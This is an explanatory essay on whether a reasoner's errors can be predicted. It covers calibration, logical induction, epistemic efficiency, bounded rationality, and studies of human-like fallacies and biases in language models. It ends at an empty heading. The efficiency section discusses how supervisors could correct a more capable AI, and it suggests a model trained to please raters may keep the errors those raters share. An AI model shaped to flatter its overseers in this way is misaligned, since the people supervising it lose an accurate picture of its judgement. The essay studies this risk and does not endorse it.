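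A program that forecasts probabilities instead of bits can also be made to err systematically. The sequence's builder can write 0 whenever the program gives a 1 more than a 50% chance, and 1 otherwise. Every forecast above 50% is then too high and every other forecast is too low, so an observer who knows this rule can predict the direction of each error.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives the simpler ones more weight. This method learns every pattern that a computer can generate, but no computer can calculate its forecasts exactly. A computer can only approximate them, with no way to determine how close the approximation is. Sterkenburg concludes that the diagonal argument also rules out a universal learning machine that is computable only in this weaker sense.

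If a computer can generate a sequence, the program that generates it also predicts it perfectly, so the argument does not show that some sequence defeats every program. It also does not show that a particular forecaster will do badly in practice, since the weather, for example, does not depend on the forecast. Carnap made a related reply to Putnam, who had used the example of a law under which every prime-numbered position in a sequence is red. Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously, so a theory of learning need not cover it. If the patterns that occur in the world all come from a suitably limited family, one program can learn them all.

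Rivals, however, can react to what they expect a reasoner to do. In simulated nuclear crises, for example, opponents exploited one language model's predictable passivity. Someone with a copy of a deterministic program could follow Putnam's recipe literally by running the copy before choosing each move.

### Calibration against any sequence

A forecaster might aim only for calibration, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. No forecasting method without randomness can guarantee even this, because for any such method there is a possible sequence of weather in which it stays dry whenever the forecast is above 50% and rains otherwise. Oakes (1985) proved a version of this in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* for forecasters who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, showing that no set of starting beliefs guarantees calibrated forecasts whatever happens.

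Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an opponent who knows the method and sees all past forecasts picks the outcomes, as long as the opponent fixes each one without seeing the forecaster's random choice. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe this as the usual assumption in later work.

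One method can be illustrated with a weather forecaster who may only give chances of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each value, she records whether it has rained more or less often than she said. After forecasts of 0%, it cannot have rained less often than she said, and after forecasts of 100%, it cannot have rained more often. So unless one of the values has a balanced record, there must be two neighbouring values, such as 40% and 50%, where it has rained more often than she said after the lower forecast and less often than she said after the higher one.

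The forecaster chooses between 40% and 50% with a weighted coin toss. Rain would worsen her record at 40% and improve her record at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. An opponent who can't see the result of the toss can't reliably worsen her records by more than a small amount, which depends on the gap between neighbouring values. With the usual methods, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

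Calibration alone doesn't show expertise, though. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day, the same pattern as the 101010 above. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first can tell which days will be rainy. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score because anyone can achieve calibration with enough forecasts.

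The second forecaster also makes systematic errors. Her forecast is 50 points too low on every wet day and 50 points too high on every dry day, and a neighbour who has noticed the pattern can predict both errors. The errors cancel out only in the overall average. So a claim that a reasoner is unbiased means little unless the person making it specifies which groups of cases they checked.

The natural remedy is to check more groups. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, studied a stricter standard that requires forecasts to be calibrated on every set of days a computer could pick out in advance. Any two forecasters who meet this standard using the same information must agree in the long run, which rules out the 50% forecaster. But no method a computer can run is guaranteed to meet it on every sequence. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, shows that a forecaster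 can pass every calibration test a computer could run, but only by using a method that no computer could carry out. A forecaster that runs on a computer can therefore be guaranteed to pass only a smaller set of tests.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, gives a way to choose that smaller set. It considers a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, the reasoner might be asked whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The question has a definite answer, but a reasoner that has not done the calculation has good reason to be unsure.

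Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In the logician's sense of "implies", any statement implies a true one, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true statement of arithmetic. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace consistency with a test based on betting. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A separate program slowly proves theorems, which settle what the shares are worth.

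The traders are programs that use past and current prices to choose what to buy and sell. Each one effectively tests for a particular pattern of error. One might buy shares in statements of a certain form whenever they cost less than 90 cents, because such statements have usually turned out to be true. Another might compare the prices of a statement and its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the other. It can profit from the inconsistency without interpreting the statement.

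A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible winnings are not. Suppose the reasoner always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Every share it buys after that earns a guaranteed 50 cents, so its winnings can grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

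Garrabrant and colleagues construct a reasoner that satisfies this condition. On each day, their algorithm combines the trading strategies it has listed so far into a single firm, giving each strategy a limited budget and later strategies less weight. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third, and so on, so its total winnings never reach $1. If any single strategy could win without limit, the firm would too, because it always holds a fixed fraction of that strategy's bets and can lose only a limited amount on the others.

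Such prices exist only if traders respond smoothly to small changes in price. Consider a statement that is true if its own price today is below 50 cents, and false otherwise. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would make at least 50 cents a day at any price. The definition excludes this trader because it switches abruptly from buying to selling. A trader that responds smoothly, buying at 40 cents and selling at 60, must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

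The self-referring statement is another form of Putnam's recipe, since it is true when its price is low and false when its price is high. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the diagonal argument, without refuting it, by allowing only traders that cannot react to the exact price. Foster and Vohra similarly avoided it by hiding the coin toss. An observer who could react to the exact price could still predict the reasoner's errors on such statements every day.

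### Bias in the limit, but no deadline

The criterion has strong consequences for bias. Take a list of statements that the theorem-proving program will eventually settle one way or the other. Let *p*ᵢ be the price of the *i*th statement on day *i*, and let *t*ᵢ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A rule for choosing which statements to examine gives each one a weight *w*ᵢ, which in the simplest case is 1 for those chosen and 0 for the rest. The bias on the chosen statements up to day *n* is then the average error:

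bias = Σ *w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if this average converges as *n* grows, it converges to zero. The result holds for every efficient rule that never stops choosing statements, including rules that depend smoothly on the prices. This standard is harder to cheat than calibration. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true less than 80% of the time could improve its calibration by also labelling some certainties "80%", but the average for a rule that chose only those certainties would not be zero.

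Sometimes the average never settles. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the statements in a group are true or all are false, depending on whether one unpredictable digit of pi is even. The best probability for each statement is 50%. But if a group of a billion statements turns out true, the reasoner will appear to have been far too pessimistic until an even larger group turns out false. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the average keeps coming back towards zero. The bias does vanish if the reasoner learns whether each chosen statement is true before it has to assign a probability to the next.

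No guarantee comes with a deadline, and no program could calculate one. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement, the day by which its price must pass 99 cents if it is provable, and likewise for 99.9 cents and every closer approach to $1. Anyone could then find out whether a statement is provable by waiting to see whether its price missed a deadline, because the price of an unprovable statement always settles below $1 and would eventually miss one. But logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every statement, whether it is provable.

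The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it finds prices by trying one possibility after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and offer the method as a theoretical ideal. It shows that a computable reasoner can eventually eliminate every bias that efficient tests can find, but it gives no assurance to someone who needs an answer by a deadline.

### Errors that we could not predict

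Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed a standard called epistemic efficiency. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, says an agent meets this standard, relative to a given person and subject, if that person cannot predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligent AI would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, and its estimate might be far off. But we should not expect to know in advance that the estimate will be 10% too high. Any reasoning we used to predict this would also be available to the AI, which could then lower its estimate.

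Yudkowsky's main comparison is with share prices. They are sometimes badly wrong and can crash, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in a large company's price over the next month. He uses chess to show that efficiency depends on the observer. An ordinary player who sees a strong program make a strange move should assume the move is good. At the time of writing, he thought a grandmaster with hours to study the position might still be right to call the move a mistake.

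The argument is weakest where it moves from reasoning that an AI could do to corrections that it actually makes. One commenter on the page offers a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient. The commenter argues that it would not knowingly keep a bias and would be better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, so it would already have removed any error that people could predict. The second premise assumes most of what the proof is meant to establish. A reasoner can be better than people at almost everything and still have a blind spot about itself.

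Markets are hard to predict because anyone who spots a predictable error can make money by trading on it, which moves the price and removes the error. Traders in logical induction correct errors in the same way. Yudkowsky notes that companies are not efficient in this sense. A firm may keep a bad chief executive for years while investors agree that he should go, because they have no way to profit from correcting the mistake. An AI system trained to please human raters may be more like a company than a market, at least for errors that the raters share.

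Another commenter objects that few arguments about superintelligence need the assumption, because an AI can be valuable or dangerous long before it beats people in every respect. That seems right, but efficiency still matters to anyone who supervises an AI. People who can predict how a system errs can correct its answers even when it is more capable than they are, but otherwise their corrections will on average make its answers worse.

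To show that an AI is not efficient, somebody would have to state a correction in advance, such as "cut its cost estimates by 10%", apply it to new questions, and find that the corrected answers are closer to the truth. The questions must be new because anyone can find a pattern in old errors. The number of people who try also matters. If a hundred people each propose a worthless correction, and each correction has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, about five will pass. The language models that leaned towards "more" or "less" depending on a question's wording were not efficient relative to the experimenters who had predicted this.

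Showing that an AI is efficient is much harder, because a test that finds no bias may simply have been too small. Suppose an AI's estimates are typically off by 30% in either direction at random, and are also 10% too high on average. The random part of the average error over *n* independent questions is about 30%/√*n*, so a tester needs 36 questions to reduce it to 5%, half the size of the bias. For a bias of 1%, the same ratio requires 3,600 questions, and open-ended work seldom supplies that many with known answers.

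In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to state a related idea precisely, as a requirement on algorithms that estimate mathematical quantities without proving the answer. ARC calls this requirement the "principle of unpredictable errors".

### The cost of thinking

The discussion so far leaves out the time and computation that thinking requires. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research, argued from the 1950s that real decision-makers have too little time, information and computing ability to search for the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) extend this idea by treating human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. On this view, the best available strategy can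 include predictable errors.

For example, a reasoner might start with an estimate that is 100 too low. Each step of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error but adds a penalty of 2, and each unit of error in the final answer adds a penalty of 1. After *n* steps the remaining error is 100 × 0.8ⁿ, so the total penalty is 100 × 0.8ⁿ + 2*n*.

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
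|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 10 | 42.8 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 20 | 30.7 |
| 11 | 8.6 | 22 | 30.6 |
| 12 | 6.9 | 24 | 30.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 40 | 41.2 |

The eleventh step removes about 2.1 units of error, slightly more than the penalty of 2 for taking it, but the twelfth would remove only 1.7. The best policy is therefore to stop after eleven steps, which leaves the answer about nine units from the truth, on the side of the starting point. Starting again from the same place gives the same error, so averaging repeated answers would not help.

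In general, if each step of thinking carries a penalty *c*, the best policy stops when the remaining error is between 4*c* and 5*c*. Cutting that penalty to a tenth reduces the final error to about a tenth, but takes roughly ten more steps. Some error remains as long as the penalty is above zero. Doubling the penalty for each unit of error has the same effect as halving the penalty for each step, so a reasoner should think longer when more is at stake.

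*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) found the same effect in a more realistic model. The reasoner in this model starts with a guess and repeatedly makes random changes to it, favouring values that fit the evidence. After enough changes, it visits each value with the right probability, whatever the first guess was. But it can make fairly good decisions long before then. If time is valuable, it may be best to stop while the answers still lean towards the first guess, much as people's estimates lean towards an anchor.

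The theory makes testable predictions, though a critic could object that a theorist can excuse any error by assuming that thinking took enough effort. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors in two experiments. As the theory predicts, people moved less far from the anchor when the penalty for time was higher and further when the penalty for errors was higher. This is good evidence that people trade accuracy against effort, but not that they strike the best possible balance. The trade-off also doesn't explain errors such as the one in the Linda problem, where the right answer takes no more work than the wrong one once a person has noticed the rule.

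The bias in the stopping example can be avoided. Each step removes a fifth of the gap, so the remaining gap is always four times the distance just moved. A reasoner that knew this could take one step, see that it had moved 20, add another 80 and be exactly right at a total cost of 2. The bias is unavoidable only if the reasoner does not know how fast its errors shrink, or if finding out would add more to the total cost than it saves. In harder problems progress is irregular, and a single attempt reveals little about how much is left. Somebody with records of thousands of earlier attempts might still know the average shortfall, and could work out how to correct the next answer before the reasoner gave it.

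## Human fallacies in 38 language models

A theory of how people think can help predict their errors, and it might also predict the errors of a machine that learned from human writing. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 38 language models in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. They gave the models logic problems on which, according to the theory, people will draw a particular wrong conclusion. The more capable models were no more accurate on these problems than the weaker ones, but more of their errors tended to be the predicted ones.

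### Treating a premise as a question

The philosopher Philipp Koralus and his colleagues developed the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). According to the theory, people treat a statement that leaves several possibilities open as a question, and the next thing they learn as the answer.

*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) illustrates this with a hand of cards. The hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. In several experiments, most people concluded that it must contain a queen. A conclusion follows only if it holds in every hand that makes both statements true, and one such hand below has no queen.

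| Hand | Ace and queen, or king and jack? | Ace? | Queen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace, queen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ace, king, jack | Yes | Yes | No |
| King, jack | Yes | No | No |

According to the theory, people hear the first statement as the question "Is this the ace-and-queen hand or the king-and-jack hand?" They take the news that there is an ace as the answer, so they rule out the king-and-jack hand and conclude that there is a queen.

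The same habit often gives the right answer. Suppose that if a hand has an ace, it also has a king. The question is then whether the hand has both cards or no ace. The second premise, "There is an ace", answers the question, and the conclusion that there is a king is correct.

People can avoid the mistake by asking another question before they accept the answer. If they ask whether the king-and-jack hand might also hold an ace, that possibility splits in two, one with an ace and one without. Learning that there is an ace then leaves two possibilities, only one of which has a queen. Koralus and his colleagues have proved that a reasoner whose conclusions would stay the same whatever further questions they asked obeys the rules of logic and probability. But asking every question takes too much effort for most purposes.

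The theory also predicts that people make the mistake less often when they hear about the ace first, because they don't yet have a question for it to answer. Experiments confirm that the mistake is less common in this order.

### How the models were tested

The researchers have turned the theory into a program, PyETR, that predicts what people will conclude from a set of premises. Richardson and colleagues started with a few known patterns and altered them at random, for example by negating a claim or adding a new one, until they had 383 problems for which the program predicted a fallacy.

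They then put each problem into one of 12 settings, most of them imaginary, such as an alchemist's laboratory with substances called cosmic dust and vital mercury. This prevented the models from relying on remembered answers or knowledge of the real world. They asked the models what followed, if anything, and warned them that the answer might be nothing.

Another model translated each reply into formal notation without seeing the premises. One program checked whether the reply followed logically, and PyETR checked whether the theory predicted that people would accept it. A reply that failed the logical check but matched the theory's prediction counted as a human-like fallacy. One problem had two premises: moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. This does not follow, because the first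 premise is true whether or not moon 2 is visible, and the second could be true because of asteroid B alone.

"Human-like" here means that a reply matches what a theory predicts people would say. The researchers did not test people on the 383 problems. The evidence for the theory comes from simpler problems, such as one in which 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that a player called Mary had an ace. People might make quite different mistakes on the longer generated problems, some of which have five premises.

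As in the old objection to the Linda problem, a listener may assume that a speaker who offers two descriptions means each to be complete, which would rule out a hand with an ace, a king and a jack. The words "at least" prevent that reading in the card example, but the generated problems don't include them. Some of the predicted fallacies may therefore be reasonable guesses about what the speaker meant.

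### The make-up of errors and the number of errors

The models gave logically correct answers to 40.6% of the problems on average, with individual models ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Richardson and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and found no detectable relationship between this rating and accuracy. But the share of wrong answers that were predicted fallacies rose with the rating (ρ = 0.360, p = 0.0265).

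That share is a different quantity from the error rate, as three invented models show.

| | Wrong answers per 100 problems | Predicted fallacies among them | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Model B | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Model C | 20 | 12 | 60% |

A and B are equally accurate, but someone who knows the theory can anticipate half of B's errors and only a quarter of A's. C has the highest share of fallacies among its errors, yet it commits the fewest fallacies. This share can therefore rise whether the number of fallacies rises or falls. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's rating and the proportion of all its answers that were fallacies. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), is easy to misread as saying that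 stronger models commit more fallacies.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica had seen a similar shift in 2023, when they gave three OpenAI models 61 problems from a book about the theory. The last two rows of this table follow from their figures.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Predicted fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Any other wrong answer | 26% | 19% | 2% |
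| Fallacies as a share of wrong answers | 41% | 63% | 94% |

GPT-4 was right more often than GPT-3 and also committed more fallacies. Both were possible because other kinds of wrong answer had almost disappeared. The rise in fallacies was clear only when the models had to produce a conclusion themselves. When asked whether a given conclusion followed, the three models accepted 18%, 23% and 20% of the fallacies, which is no real trend.

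That test covered only three models, all from one company, and some of its problems were famous enough that they were probably in the models' training data. The later study addressed both weaknesses. However, Koralus is an author of the theory and of both tests, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Reversing the premises

Richardson and colleagues also presented the problems with the premises in reverse order. The order of the premises doesn't affect the logic, but the theory predicts that reversing them will prevent many fallacies. In one problem, Google's Gemma 2 9B was told that either reality warping moves matter or precognition bends space, and then given the uninformative statement that reality warping either does or does not move matter. It concluded that reality warping moves matter. When given a problem of the same form with the uninformative statement first, it correctly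 answered that nothing definite followed.

Reversing the order turned between 20% and 88% of fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models. This supports the theory more directly than the correlation with capability does, because the experimenters changed the order themselves. But some of the wrong answers would probably have been correct on a second attempt in the original order too. The study doesn't report how many, so the true effect of order may be smaller than these percentages.

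### How strong the trend is

The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. A value of 0.36 is modest. If we picked two models at random, the one with the higher rating would have the larger share of human-like errors about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. With only 38 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.6, so the real relationship could be negligible or fairly strong.

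The p-value means that if the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur less than 3% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, but 22 of them come from three companies, and some are closely related versions, such as Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

Chatbot Arena ratings come from visitors who see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The highest and lowest models in the study were 400 points apart, so the higher one should win about 10 votes out of 11. Visitors' votes also reflect their taste in tone and layout. If they prefer conclusions that match their own intuitions too, the ratings would favour models with human-like errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because Richardson and colleagues found the same trend when they ranked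 models by their scores on a set of standard tests, and a stronger one (ρ = 0.489) when they ranked them by the estimated computing power used to train them.

The flat accuracy is harder to interpret because any reply that followed from the premises counted as correct. A model could pass by repeating a premise or by saying that nothing followed, so a weak model that gave safe answers could score as well as a strong one that attempted riskier conclusions.

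The prompt also told the models to answer immediately, so for most of them the study measured something like a first impression. Reasoning models could still write up to 2,400 tokens before answering. One of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, seems to have avoided the fallacies almost completely. Reversing the premises removed half of its fallacies, but the test statistic was only 0.58, which matches a drop from two fallacies to one in 383 problems. The same calculation gives about 110 fallacies for a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a higher Arena rating.

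The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on later ones. The result is good evidence about how models changed between 2023 and early 2025, but it may not hold for the reasoning models that have become common since.

### Believable conclusions

Richardson and colleagues used imaginary settings because familiar content itself distorts reasoning. For example, many people accept as valid the argument that all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form, since the readers who write essays or are professors may not include any students. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect.

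In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave new problems of this type to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5. People and all the models did better when logic and belief agreed. People and most of the models also made the same main error. They tended to accept an argument with a believable conclusion, whether or not the argument was valid.

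The results were less alike on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. To test the rule, one must turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it. Most people correctly choose D, but they pick 3 far more often than 7, even though nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. People do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

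Realistic rules helped the models too. But the larger models were generally more accurate than people and made different errors. They chose the equivalent of D and 3 less often than people did, and more often chose a card like F, to which the rule does not apply. The exact pattern depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' answers, so it is only moderate evidence that the models' errors really differ from people's.

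Later models vary widely in how much believability affects them. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that 12 of 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point to 47.

| Model | Correct when logic and belief agree | Correct when they conflict | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
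| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 35% | 47 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86% | 58% | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 92% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 1 |

The most accurate models have almost lost this human weakness, so greater capability does not make models more human-like in every respect. One reasoning model in the table, Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, has a large gap. Writing out the steps often helps, but *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose written steps looked logical and still ended at the believable answer. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that divided each system's accuracy by a penalty for content effects.

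### Whether models inherit fallacies from human text

The obvious explanation is that models copy the mistakes in the human writing they learn from. Richardson and colleagues mention a more specific possibility, that developers increasingly train strong models on people's written reasoning, including its fallacies.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue that a model could learn the fallacies even from text in which the reasoning is nearly all correct. If people use the same question-and-answer habit for good and bad inferences, a model that learns the habit by imitating the good ones will also make the bad ones. This would explain why GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 yet committed more fallacies. It also implies that removing mistakes from the training text would not help much.

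The Wason results count somewhat against simple copying, because a model that had copied people's answers should choose D and 3. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that content effects arise because most of what people write about is believable, so leaning towards believable statements helps a model predict text, just as it usually helps a person be right about the world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) similarly suggests that valid arguments in ordinary text usually start from true premises, so a model sees few examples that would teach it to separate "valid" from "true".

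*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that content effects do not require human text. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on artificial rankings of items, with one ranking appearing far more often than the rest. They gave the networks statements that reversed this familiar ranking and asked questions about the reversed ranking. When the networks answered without intermediate steps, they mostly followed the familiar ranking and did worse than chance on items that were not next to each other. With enough steps, their accuracy recovered. When the researchers erased the part of the networks' internal representation that stored the familiar ranking, the bias disappeared, but step-by-step reasoning still worked.

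Large language models behaved similarly when statements contradicted real facts, such as the order of American states by population. They did worse with reversed facts than with true ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. More reasoning improved their accuracy on the reversed facts in 98 of the 110. So a content effect can arise in any system that has strong memories and can reason from new information. But this does not explain the card fallacy, which occurs even when the problem is about cosmic dust.

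A better rival explanation for the card fallacy is that keeping every possibility open takes a lot of computation. Ten independent either-or statements allow 1,024 combinations, and a reasoner that discards alternatives early has far fewer to track. A machine with limited time might adopt this shortcut without any human example, much as the best policy in the stopping problem still left some error. The near absence of fallacies in o1-mini fits this explanation, although one model is weak evidence. An experiment by Koralus and Wang-Maścianica also fits. They told models to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives, which prevented 14 of 17 fallacies in GPT-3.5, while a plain instruction to reason step by step prevented 4. In GPT-4, however, the special instruction prevented 7 of 19 and the plain one prevented 8.

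Many newer models also do not interpret language as people ordinarily do, which one might not expect if imitation of people were the main influence. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5, with 313 people. When Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed, people normally infer that he did not get the money. Some models kept strictly to logic, which leaves the matter open because he might have earned the money some other way.

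Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found that reasoning models are especially inclined to follow textbook logic. These models almost always accepted the inference from "2 + 2 is not 5" to "if 2 + 2 is 5, then there is a blue car outside". The inference is valid in classical logic, where any "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, but it strikes most people as absurd. In several cases, ordinary models that wrote out their steps came closer to everyday judgement than comparable reasoning models. Training on mathematics and science may have replaced some human reasoning habits with formal ones.

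An experiment could separate these explanations of the card fallacy. Researchers would train one model on ordinary text, a second on the same text with the fallacies removed, and a third on artificial problems with correct solutions and no human writing. If models copy mistakes, only the first should commit the fallacy. If they learn the habit from good reasoning, the first two should commit it. If the cause is the demands of tracking alternatives, all three should. Russin and colleagues note that it would be difficult to control a large language model's training data in this way, so they used small networks.

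## Whether longer thinking removes decision biases

Most of the models in Richardson and colleagues' study had to answer immediately, so a little thought might have corrected their fallacies. Many psychologists explain human biases with dual-process theory, in which fast, intuitive thinking produces errors such as anchoring and framing effects, and slow, deliberate thinking can override them. In Lieder and Griffiths' theory of limited computation, each extra step of thought moves an estimate further from its anchor, so longer thinking should reduce anchoring. If reasoning models deliberate in a similar way, they should be less biased than ordinary models, and their biases should shrink as they think for longer.

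*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested both predictions on seven models and found no support for either. Some other researchers have found that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but few varied the amount of thinking while keeping the model the same.

### From GPT-3 to a benchmark of 30 biases

Researchers first tested language models with questions that had revealed human biases. Kraishan recounts that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found several human-like errors in GPT-3, and that in 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that intuitive errors seen in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. GPT-3 committed the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem, but *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a later experiment in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgements,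 while people broke it in 58.5% of theirs.

A model may do well on a famous question because it has read the answer, so researchers also needed many new questions. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues wrote a template for each of 30 biases and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management decisions. With five variations of each, this gave 30,000 tests. They checked 300 by hand and found flaws in three. They then tested 20 models and found each of the 30 biases in at least some of them.

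Each test has two versions. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must decide what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. In the control version, the model picks the share from eleven options, from 0% to 100%. In the treatment version, the model first answers whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. This is a weaker test of anchoring than the wheel-of-fortune experiment, because a model might reasonably treat 87% as a number somebody chose for a reason.

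The scores also depend on what comes earlier in the conversation. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, reran tests for nine of the biases with a user message added before the test. Even a neutral message increased the average size of the bias in seven of eight models, in one case from 0.350 to 0.436. In the eighth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average fell from 0.393 to 0.293.

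### Better beliefs, more human preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models improve, their biases do not all change in the same direction. They asked 12 models 16 questions from psychology, 100 times each. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as how likely something is, and six were about preferences.

Larger and newer models answered questions about beliefs more rationally, but they answered questions about preferences more like people do. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

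One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both parts, the certain option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second.

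Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help models learn statistics. They did not test this explanation. The pattern may also arise because the models had read about these well-known experiments. Textbooks usually give the correct answer to a probability question, but for a choice between gambles they report what most people chose. The large models' beliefs were not fully rational either. They forecast a random series accurately one step ahead, but five steps ahead they expected past values to persist too strongly, as people do.

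All 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. If the trend had continued, later models would have shown less anchoring, which is an error of belief, and more human-like loss aversion, which is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Kraishan found nearly the opposite for these two biases.

### How the thinking experiment worked

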